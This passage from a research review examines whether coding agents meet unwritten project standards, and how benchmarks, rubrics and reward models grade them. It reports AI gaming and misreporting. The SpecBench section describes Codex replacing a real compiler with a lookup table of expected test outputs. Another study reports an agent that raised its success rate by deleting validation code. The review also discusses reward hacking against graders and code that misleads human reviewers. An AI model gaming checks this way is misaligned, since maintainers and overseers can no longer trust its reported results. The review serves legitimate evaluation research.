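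An agent then transferred each surviving requirement to a compatible place in another project. It introduced a bug there and wrote an issue describing the symptom, a functional test for the bug, and a constraint test for the reviewer's requirement. It also wrote two reference fixes, one of which deliberately breaks the requirement. In the Stata export task, for example, both fixes raise the error, but only the compliant one names the data type. The researchers kept a task only if the tests gave these results:

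| State of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | Pass | Not needed |
| With the bug added | Fail | Not needed |
| Bug plus the non-compliant fix | Pass | Fail |
| Bug plus the compliant fix | Pass | Pass |

The non-compliant fix shows that the requirement adds something to the issue, and the compliant fix shows that one patch can satisfy both the issue and the requirement. A language model and then human reviewers removed tasks with other faults, such as a constraint test that enforced something its description didn't mention.

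### GPT-5.5 with and without the constraint

He and colleagues define three rates. Let N be the number of tasks, N_F the number of patches that pass the functional tests, and N_FC the number that pass both sets of tests.

- Functional success rate = N_F ÷ N
- Constraint following rate = N_FC ÷ N_F
- Joint success rate = N_FC ÷ N

The hidden failure rate is 1 minus the constraint following rate. It is the share of functionally successful patches that break the constraint.

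Each model attempted every task twice, once with a written description of the constraint and once without it. The agent software, the 100-step limit and the hidden tests were the same both times. With the constraint stated, GPT-5.5 produced 227 patches that passed the functional tests, a functional success rate of 74.9% (227/303). Of these, 160 also passed the constraint tests, so its constraint following rate was 70.5% (160/227) and its joint success rate was 52.8% (160/303). The other 67 were hidden failures, a rate of 29.5% (67/227).

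The published percentages imply 229 functional successes and 125 joint successes when the constraint is not stated. The other 104 functional successes (45.4%) are hidden failures. Stating the constraint lowered this rate by 15.9 points, or about a third.

Of every 100 passing patches, about 55 met the requirement when it was unstated, another 16 met it only when it was described, and 29 or 30 broke it even then. This assumes that the two sets of passing patches are comparable, which is reasonable for GPT-5.5 because they are almost the same size. The 55 give some support to the view that models can infer standards, although a model may have met many of these requirements by following general good coding practice rather than by reading the project.

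### Other models and the cost in working code

| Model | Hidden failure rate, without → with the constraint | Functional successes | Joint successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% → 29.5% | 229 → 227 | 125 → 160 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% → 35.8% | 217 → 187 | 110 → 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.8% → 35.6% | 212 → 202 | 115 → 130 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.2% → 53.6% | 48 → 28 | 10 → 13 |

All four models complied more often but fixed fewer bugs when given the constraint. He and colleagues suggest that the constraint may make a repair more complex and steer the agent away from a simpler patch that would have worked.

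This loss makes the hidden failure rate misleading for the weaker models. With the constraint, GPT-5.4-mini's hidden failures fell by 40, from 107 to 67, but its joint successes rose by only 10 because its functional successes fell by 30. For GPT-5.5, hidden failures fell by 37 and joint successes rose by 35, so nearly all of the drop was a real improvement.

When given the constraint, the three stronger models followed some kinds less often than others. They complied in 46% to 63% of their working patches when the constraint called for a more general fix, such as repairing every function with the same fault instead of just one. The range was 54% to 63% for cleaning up resources and 51% to 68% for encoding and escaping text. The models did better at preserving the order of items or arguments (75% to 80%), distinguishing a missing value from an empty one (74% to 82%), and maintaining compatibility,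 which was the issue in the Pydantic review (71% to 77%). This ranking is only approximate because some categories are small and many tasks belong to more than one.

### How far the SWE-Gate result reaches

Each model ran once per condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, GPT-5.5's gain of 11.5 points in joint success has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 19 points. For the other three models, the interval includes zero. Both runs used the same tasks, so the true intervals are probably somewhat narrower.

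Some of the remaining failures may come from unclear descriptions or overly strict tests rather than from the models. The compliant fix proves that a solution exists, but the agent that wrote it also wrote the constraint test. We don't know how often a skilled programmer who saw only the issue and the constraint would pass. If the pass rate were 85%, these flaws might account for half of GPT-5.5's hidden failures.

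The 45.4% figure is also a poor estimate of how often working code breaks unwritten standards in general. SWE-Gate includes only tasks where a natural fix can violate the constraint, and the maintainers of the project that received the bug may never have asked for that constraint.

More importantly, the filter removed much of what reviewers ask for, such as clearer names and consistent formatting. Stating these requirements could help more than stating the ones that remain in SWE-Gate, since renaming a variable is easy. It could also help less, because an instruction like "use clearer names" leaves most of the judgement to the model.

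*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) linked 495 real issues from six projects to 1,787 design constraints from past reviews. Agents first wrote a patch, then received the relevant constraints and revised it. Three language models voted on whether each patch complied. The share of patches that broke at least one applicable constraint fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models passed fewer tests after revising.

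These reductions are smaller than SWE-Gate's, but the measure is stricter, because an issue has between three and four constraints on average and breaking any one counts as a failure. The judges' vote also matched human experts on only 81% of a sample, so some of the remaining violations may be judging errors. Some failures do look genuine. One agent was told to reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions, but its revised patch used them in some cases and reimplemented the same logic in others.

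### Many rules at once

SWE-Gate states one constraint, and it is always relevant. A real project has dozens, and most don't apply to a given change. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* tested this with 823 written rules from the documentation of 12 projects. Automated checkers applied the rules to agents' work on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one condition, the agent got the documents' URLs and an instruction to consult them. In the other, it got a local file listing the project's rules.

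Agents rarely consulted the web pages. They tried to fetch one in 28.9% of runs and obtained any rules in 12.6%, so the first condition was close to having no rules at all. With the local file, average compliance rose by 8.75 points, while the share of tasks solved fell by less than one point. The size of the gain depended on the kind of rule. These are the compliance rates for agents using the OpenHands software, averaged over four models:

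| Kind of rule | Web addresses | Local file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull request and release information | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Rules on AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |

Commit conventions are often arbitrary. Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask forbids one, so a model can hardly guess the rule but can easily follow it once told. For such rules, the problem is mostly missing information. Models already followed most language style rules. Documentation rules are the worst case for written standards, because models broke more than a third of them with or without the list of rules. Some of these violations may be false positives, since two human annotators accepted 87% of a sample of the checkers.

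The number of rules matters even if a longer list doesn't make each one harder to follow. An average run involved 22.6 applicable rules. Among runs that solved the task, the local file reduced the mean number of violations from 7.7 to 6.6. If a change must satisfy 23 rules, and the model follows each one independently with probability p, then:

P(no violations) = p²³

If a model follows each rule with probability p = 0.90, the chance that a change has no violations is about 9%. For that chance to reach 50%, p would have to be 0.97. Reviewers overlook many small violations, so a project can accept a change that breaks several of these rules. But a model that follows each rule most of the time will still often break one that matters.

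*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* didn't vary the length of its list of rules, so it can't show whether extra rules distract the model. Several benchmarks test more generally whether models follow explicit instructions when coding. *CIFE* (2025) uses constraints such as setting a random seed before generating random numbers. *OctoBench* (2026) keeps instructions from several sources in force throughout a task, and *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) spreads instructions over several turns of a conversation.

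### Rules that require an agent to stop

Some projects forbid AI-written contributions or require a person to take over at some point. An agent can comply with these rules by stopping, which takes no programming skill. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) compared such rules with rules that add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI. Quoting the disclosure rule to the agent raised compliance from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5. Quoting a ban on AI contributions left refusals at 0% for three of the four agents and raised them to 10% for GPT-5.5. No agent handed the work over to a person.

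When the user asked for a change that the project's rule prohibited, the agents almost always did what the user asked. Neither missing information nor a lack of coding ability explains these results. Developers probably train agents to finish the task, so better wording in a policy file seems unlikely to change this behavior much.

### Agents with and without context files

Controlled studies have found that context files, which can state a project's requirements, have little effect on task success. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from projects whose developers had written context files. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant.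 The model-written files increased the cost of a run by 20% to 23% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents generally followed the instructions, however. They used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But the study measured success by whether tests passed, and instructions on how to word errors could make maintainers more likely to accept a patch without affecting its test results. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to requirements that an agent wouldn't otherwise find, such as unusual conventions.

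*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on test results, in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Khatri inspected the near misses and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. In one, the agent retried a request after the login token had expired, whereas the project's solution refreshed the token beforehand. Unless the task description asked for that approach, it could equally count as an unstated design preference.

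Studies disagree somewhat about how context files affect running time and token use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which a context file was associated with a 28.6% shorter running time and 16.6% fewer tokens. Khatri's runs suggest how a file can save time. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt with the file in its prompt and 3.7 times without it. This comparison covers only a few tasks, but it suggests that the effect on time and tokens depends on what the file contains.

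Voria and colleagues measured compliance in ordinary development by writing scripts to check 2,053 instructions from context files against commits that agents had made in the same projects. Compliance averaged 59.8% per instruction, but the median was 100%, because agents followed many instructions every time and others never. In a sample the researchers checked, only 71% of the scripts tested the instruction correctly. The study also had no comparison without the files, so some instructions may describe what the agents would have done anyway.

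*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises two results that help separate a model's ability to follow a rule from its attention to that rule. ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in a context file into automatic checks, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. If the models were the same in both conditions, they were able to follow many of the rules they broke in the prompt-only condition. A stated rule can also have a strong effect when it is wrong. In a study by Xu and Wu, agents followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

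### An experiment that would settle the question

The existing studies vary whether the model has the requirement, but they don't separate the reasons for the failures that remain. A better experiment would give the same models the same tasks under four conditions:

1. The task alone.
2. The task and the one relevant requirement.
3. The task and that requirement in a list with 20 of the project's other rules.
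4. The same as condition 2, with a report of any violation and a chance to revise.

The requirements should come from the project's own reviews and include naming, documentation and design. Maintainers would judge the patches without knowing which condition produced them. Programmers new to the project would also do the tasks under condition 2, to show how well people do with the same information. Khatri's simulations suggest that detecting a 10-point difference takes about 120 to 200 tasks, and that adding tasks helps more than repeating runs. SWE-Gate already has more tasks than that, so a first version of the study could use its tests instead of maintainers.

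If models matched the newcomers under condition 2, the gap would be mostly due to missing information, and writing standards down would be the right priority. If they fell short under condition 2 but caught up under condition 4, that would mean they can write compliant code but don't reliably check their own work, which automatic checks or training could correct. If they fell short under both, that would suggest they lack the ability to comply. If they did worse under condition 3 than under condition 2, that would mean each added rule makes the others less effective, and a project would have to choose which standards to state.

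## Does training produce acceptable code or code that looks acceptable?

Training can teach a model to follow a standard only if the training reward depends on that standard. Since maintainers can't judge every patch a model writes in training, developers use a stand-in, such as tests, a reward model, a grader with a rubric, or a hurried human reviewer. Training raises the score the stand-in gives, but the maintainer's verdict, R(*y*), may or may not improve.

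*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score from a model acting as judge as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is anything the judge rewards without good reason, such as length. A model can get a higher reward by increasing either quality or bias. *Reward hacking*, the usual name for specification gaming in training, occurs when training increases bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

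Training is especially likely to produce code that only looks acceptable when the standards are unwritten. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that the intent behind a pull request may rest on offline discussions, project conventions or maintainers' expectations that the task description leaves out. Tests and rubrics based on that description will probably omit them too, so a patch can violate them without losing reward. Following an unwritten standard can also make the rest of the task harder. In SWE-Gate, models fixed fewer bugs when they also had to meet a reviewer's constraint. If a standard makes the rewarded part of the task harder, training will favour patches that ignore it.

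Here are invented scores for three patches that add the Pydantic feature:

| Patch | Tests | Learned grader (0 to 1) | Careful maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds a separate parameter, with brief documentation | Pass | 0.7 | Accepts |
| B: changes the core schema, with thorough documentation | Pass | 0.9 | Refuses |
| C: recognises the test inputs and returns the expected output | Pass | 0.2 | Refuses |

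The tests reward all three patches equally. The grader gives C a low score, but it has never learned that other people's tools read core schemas, so it scores B above A for its documentation. The average score is 0.6. If training subtracts this average from each patch's score, A gets +0.1 and B gets +0.3, so B, which the maintainer refuses, is reinforced three times as strongly as A, which the maintainer accepts.

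### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents work towards a set of tests. Agents were asked to build 30 programs, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests each cover a single feature, and the agent can run them any number of times. The held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine those features.

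For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter groups. A held-out test might do all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores differed widely. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have larger gaps between their visible and held-out scores, though even the strongest had some gap. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had an average gap of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts.

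Longer programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explains about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Giving agents more steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

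The clearest case of cheating involved a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and its own "compiler" looked up the answers there. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected programs only by their visible score, so it replaced the real compiler with the table.

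Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

### How much of the gap is gaming

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that did no reward hacking could still have a gap.

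Their follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. They added visible tests that combine features, which should have closed the gap if the agent had only lacked a reason to make the features work together. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, the C compiler's grew by 25 points, and several others barely changed. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points, so its improvement amounts to about three tests.

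Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous human supervision, using a different and much larger test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The suite used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs, so this looks more like an oversight than gaming, though the effect on users is the same.

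SpecBench gives only indirect evidence about training and unwritten standards, because it concerns written requirements and its agents were searching for a high score without further training. If agents neglect written requirements that the visible tests don't cover, they have even less reason to meet requirements that are neither written nor tested.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), extending training to 3,000 steps raised an agent's success rate to 65%, but the agent achieved this by removing validation code. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

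### Optimising against a reward model

A reward model can penalise faults that tests miss, but its own errors matter more as training pushes its score higher. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller model. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. This decline is called over-optimisation.

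The simplest method they tested generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest. The gold score then follows:

gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection departs from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 16 answers has an expected gold score of 0.99. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000.

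Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more preference data improved the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one used for CoRAL, had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar curve fits preference training without a separate reward model when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

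Later work has clarified how far developers can safely optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the basic experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K measures how far training moves the model from its starting point. (For choosing the best of *n* answers, K is *d*².) Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks making the answers worse, so developers can avoid much of the decline by stopping around that point. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by about 41%.

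Even this may be optimistic for unwritten standards. In both experiments, the same judge supplied the preferences and scored the result, so the preference data could reflect everything the score rewarded. Code-review pairs may not isolate a standard such as compatibility, as the Pydantic example showed, in which case more pairs of the same kind would not help.

### Accurate grading of an incomplete rubric

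*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates grader errors from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Three frontier models checked the grading. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers said the answers did not meet.

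With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The strong grader therefore prevented much of the exploitation.

The stronger grader could not make up for what the rubric left out. Even after training with it, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many of the criteria gave points for including something, which encouraged longer answers. A code rubric that gives points for documentation, tests and error handling could similarly produce patches that are tiring to review and no better designed, though this is an inference because the study did not involve code.

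### When people are the judges

Human judges can also approve bad work more often after a model is trained. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten students experienced in Python up to ten minutes to judge each program. The students were not told whether the program came from the model before or after training. Training raised the share of programs they judged correct by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved the programs' actual correctness. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

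The programming reward in this experiment didn't use human judgements, although people often cite the result as an effect of training on human approval. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own. The reward's correlation with the students' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between students. The experiment therefore suggests that training on a few simple tests can produce code that gets past people who also rely on a few simple tests.

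Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the experiment. In the half that used questions about long stories, the setup cut the stories so short that most questions couldn't be answered. After they fixed this and made other changes, including using a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. In the programming half, the setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have made the programs denser and harder to judge. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or repeat the human study, so the programming result remains untested and the size of the effect is doubtful.

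Reviewers can miss a lot even when nobody has trained the model to write code that pleases them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers built small Python functions with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the supplied checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

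Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

As training labels, these verdicts would mark three in five of the defective programs as acceptable. The confidence ratings would do little to help remove the wrong labels, though the time participants spent might help. Maintainers probably do better on code they know. But the planted defects broke written requirements or failed on unusual inputs, and participants could reread those requirements at any time. Someone who doesn't know a project has no such list of its unwritten standards.

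### Held-out checks and combined graders

Held-out tests reveal overfitting that visible tests miss, but their value depends on the kind of failure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents short programming problems and opportunities to cheat, such as storing the expected answers or editing the test files. A language model reading the code was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests added little. This result may differ from SpecBench's because stored answers are easy to see in a short program, while a faulty connection between two parts of a database may become obvious only when a test uses both. Developers would therefore benefit from using both model review and held-out tests. They also need to avoid using held-out scores to choose between versions of a model, because they would then be optimising for those tests too.

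Another remedy is to combine tests with a grader that examines the code. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, did this at Xiaomi. Their grader is an agent that compares several attempts at the same task, reads the project's code and runs its own checks. It ranks the patches that pass the tests by qualities such as minimal changes, absence of side effects and consistency with the codebase. Each passing patch gets a weight, and its share of the training credit is:

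Advantage = (1 − share of attempts that passed) × weight ÷ average weight of passing patches

Suppose two of four patches pass, with quality weights of 1 and 0.6. Tests alone would give each a credit of 0.5. Scaling that credit by each patch's weight relative to the average, 0.8, gives the better patch 0.5 × 1/0.8 = 0.625 and the other 0.375. The total credit for passing is unchanged, so quality affects only how it is divided among the passing patches. When the researchers lowered the credit of weaker patches without giving it to the better ones, training became unstable.

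Compared with training on tests alone, the method improved later pass rates on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and agents used fewer steps. Dong and colleagues also compared the quality of passing patches in a blinded evaluation, but that evaluation used a rubric. The method is a practical way to reward some qualities maintainers care about, although the grader can still miss a project's particular standards.

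Using several graders should reduce errors that the graders don't share. If three graders each miss a fault 30% of the time, independently, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if none of them treats compatibility as important, they will all miss a compatibility fault. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models, or scoring uncertain answers cautiously, reduced over-optimisation.

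*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random set of rubric criteria at each training step so that the model can't keep exploiting the same ones. This raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one medical benchmark and 7% on one research benchmark. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training begins. Neither method reliably adds standards that the rubric's writer doesn't know.

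Asking an agent to check itself for gaming has had mixed results. In an earlier version of the SpecBench work, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code that run on graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, they sped up the piece without speeding up the larger program that used it. Having the agent review its own history for such exploits reduced the rate by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some settings. On a second benchmark, the review did not consistently reduce exploitation, and in some settings exploitation increased.

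### Fresh labels and help for reviewers

A reward model learns from patches that people have already judged, but training changes the patches that the coding model writes. People can label some of the new patches and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues measured the benefit of more labels but did not compare fresh labels with old ones. Fresh labels could be more useful than the same number of old ones if a careful maintainer notices a fault that was absent from the earlier data. But hurried reviewers could repeat the mistakes that the coding model has learned to exploit.

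Reviewers also need help finding faults, which OpenAI designed CriticGPT to provide. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, at least briefly. On tasks immediately after one with a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These groups are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

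Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed in fuller testing. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Every participant received the feedback, so some of this gain may have come from practice. A project could give similar feedback by telling reviewers about bugs later found in changes they had approved.

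### Testing acceptance before and after training

The answer depends on whether a careful maintainer's verdicts improve along with the learned reviewer's scores. Researchers could test this with the blind comparison already proposed, between an agent trained on tests alone and one also trained on reviewers' verdicts. They would need to save copies of both agents before, during and after training, and have each copy attempt the same new tasks.

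Each patch should receive a score from the learned reviewer, a quick verdict from one maintainer, and a slow verdict from another who can run the code and consult colleagues. If all three improve more than they do for the agent trained on tests alone, training against the learned reviewer has made the code more acceptable. If only the learned reviewer's score rises, the model is exploiting the learned reviewer. If the quick verdicts improve too but the slow ones don't, the code only looks more acceptable. Researchers should also follow some of the merged patches for several months, because even a careful maintainer can miss a fault.

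The study would need about 390 patches from each copy to detect a rise in careful acceptance from 50% to 60%, assuming independent verdicts and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With only as many patches as METR reviewed, 296 divided between the two copies, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 16 points. It would need somewhat fewer patches if both copies attempted the same tasks.

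## When is it fair to grade an unstated requirement?

Testing whether a model meets unstated standards requires grading its code on a condition missing from the task. A patch may fail this hidden check because it breaks a standard that the project's reviewers enforce, as the first Pydantic change did, or because it is a good solution that differs from the one the check's author had in mind.

Whether a check is fair can also depend on the benchmark's purpose. Suppose a maintainer refuses a patch because of a decision made in private the week before. The refusal should count in a benchmark meant to predict what this maintainer will merge, because R(*y*) is 0. It should not count in a benchmark meant to compare the skill of two models, because neither could have known about the decision, and one that guessed right would score higher by luck. People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, so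 the second purpose matters more here.

### Hidden tests that fail valid solutions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led the company to drop the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description never gave. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

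An example of the first fault comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for Pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers declare. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. If a model writes the same logic under another name, the tests fail before checking any of its behaviour. A maintainer would be very unlikely to reject a patch for that reason, so these tests don't capture a coding standard.

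The second fault is less clear-cut. In SymPy, a mathematics library, one pull request fixed three issues with the same function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The maintainers did want all three fixes, but nothing in the description indicated that the other two were required.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are bound to be common. Even if the other 362 problems had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark.

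Unfair tests also reward models for remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, need an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description doesn't explicitly require. The model mentioned in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and then implemented it. A better programmer who had never seen the later version of Django could easily have failed.

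OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with larger tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that, to prevent unfair failures, experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, and sometimes described the interface. These were meant to give a model enough context to reproduce the accepted fix without prescribing an implementation.

This did not work well enough. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 for closer study. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the total at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true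 share could be higher, because the closer reviews did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

Some of these tasks are broken because they are too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Roughly another quarter of the tasks have tests that are too strict, or prompts that omit or misstate something important. A model that failed those tasks but solved all the rest would score about 75%, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. So it must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers unfair, whether by good guesses, luck or memory.

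OpenAI counted a task as underspecified only if a hidden test enforced something that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer. Nearby code and conventions can often settle what a prompt leaves open, so OpenAI gave the investigating agents access to each project. The standard is sensible, but people and agents don't always apply it the same way. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories that the agents had flagged in 74% of cases.

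### How FrontierCode grades a change

FrontierCode grades requirements that its prompts deliberately leave out. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, presented the first version that June in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The tasks come from 36 projects that the developers maintain.

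Each prompt has a short description of the task, about a third as long as in SWE-bench Pro, and general guidelines on testing, formatting and style like those in an AGENTS.md file. The agent has to infer the rest from the project. The grader then combines several kinds of check:

| What FrontierCode examines | How |
|---|---|
| Whether the patch solves the problem | Hidden tests |
| The same, where valid designs may differ a lot | Hidden tests that a language model first adapts to the agent's code |
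| Whether it breaks existing features or fails the build or style checks | Shell commands, which must finish without an error |
| Whether the agent's own tests are any good | The agent's tests run on the original code, where they must fail |
| Whether it changes only what it needs to | Limits on the files, the number of lines or the part of a file it may change |
| Whether the code is readable and fits the project | A language model scores the patch against a written criterion |

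Checking that the agent's own tests fail on the faulty code works because a test that passes there can't have detected the fault. The check is easy to pass when a task adds something new, though, because any test that calls a function missing from the old code will fail, whatever else it checks.

For the adapted tests, Cognition built mutagent, a tool that uses a language model to make small edits to the tests or the application code so that the two fit together. In the Pylint problem, it could replace `get_annotation` in the tests with whatever name the agent had chosen. That would remove a common cause of unfair failures, but if the model changed an expected result to match the agent's output, a wrong patch would pass.

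Some of the criteria are blockers, which can concern performance or scope as well as correctness. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Meeting minor criteria therefore can't make up for a fatal flaw, whereas it could in the rubric imagined earlier for the Pydantic task.

Blockers also make grading mistakes more serious. Suppose a task has seven blockers, and each wrongly fails 3% of good patches, independently of the others. Then about 19% of good patches (1 − 0.97⁷) would score zero.

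Cognition has authors test their own rubrics for such mistakes. The author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality, aiming for scores that range from 0 to 100%, to check whether the rubric can separate good patches from mediocre ones as well as from bad ones. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve a random subset to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

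This process is much more thorough than taking tests from old pull requests. Its main weakness is that the same person writes the reference solution and the alternative. An author who has followed some habit for years will probably follow it in both, and never notice that the rubric requires it. Solutions by people new to the project would reveal such requirements. The researchers' own attempts are the closest substitute, but they cover only some of the tasks.

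Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in two different ways. One is a lower rate of false positives (bad patches that pass) than SWE-bench Pro. The other is a reduction in misclassifications, which also include good patches that fail. Only the second would be evidence that the hidden requirements are fair.

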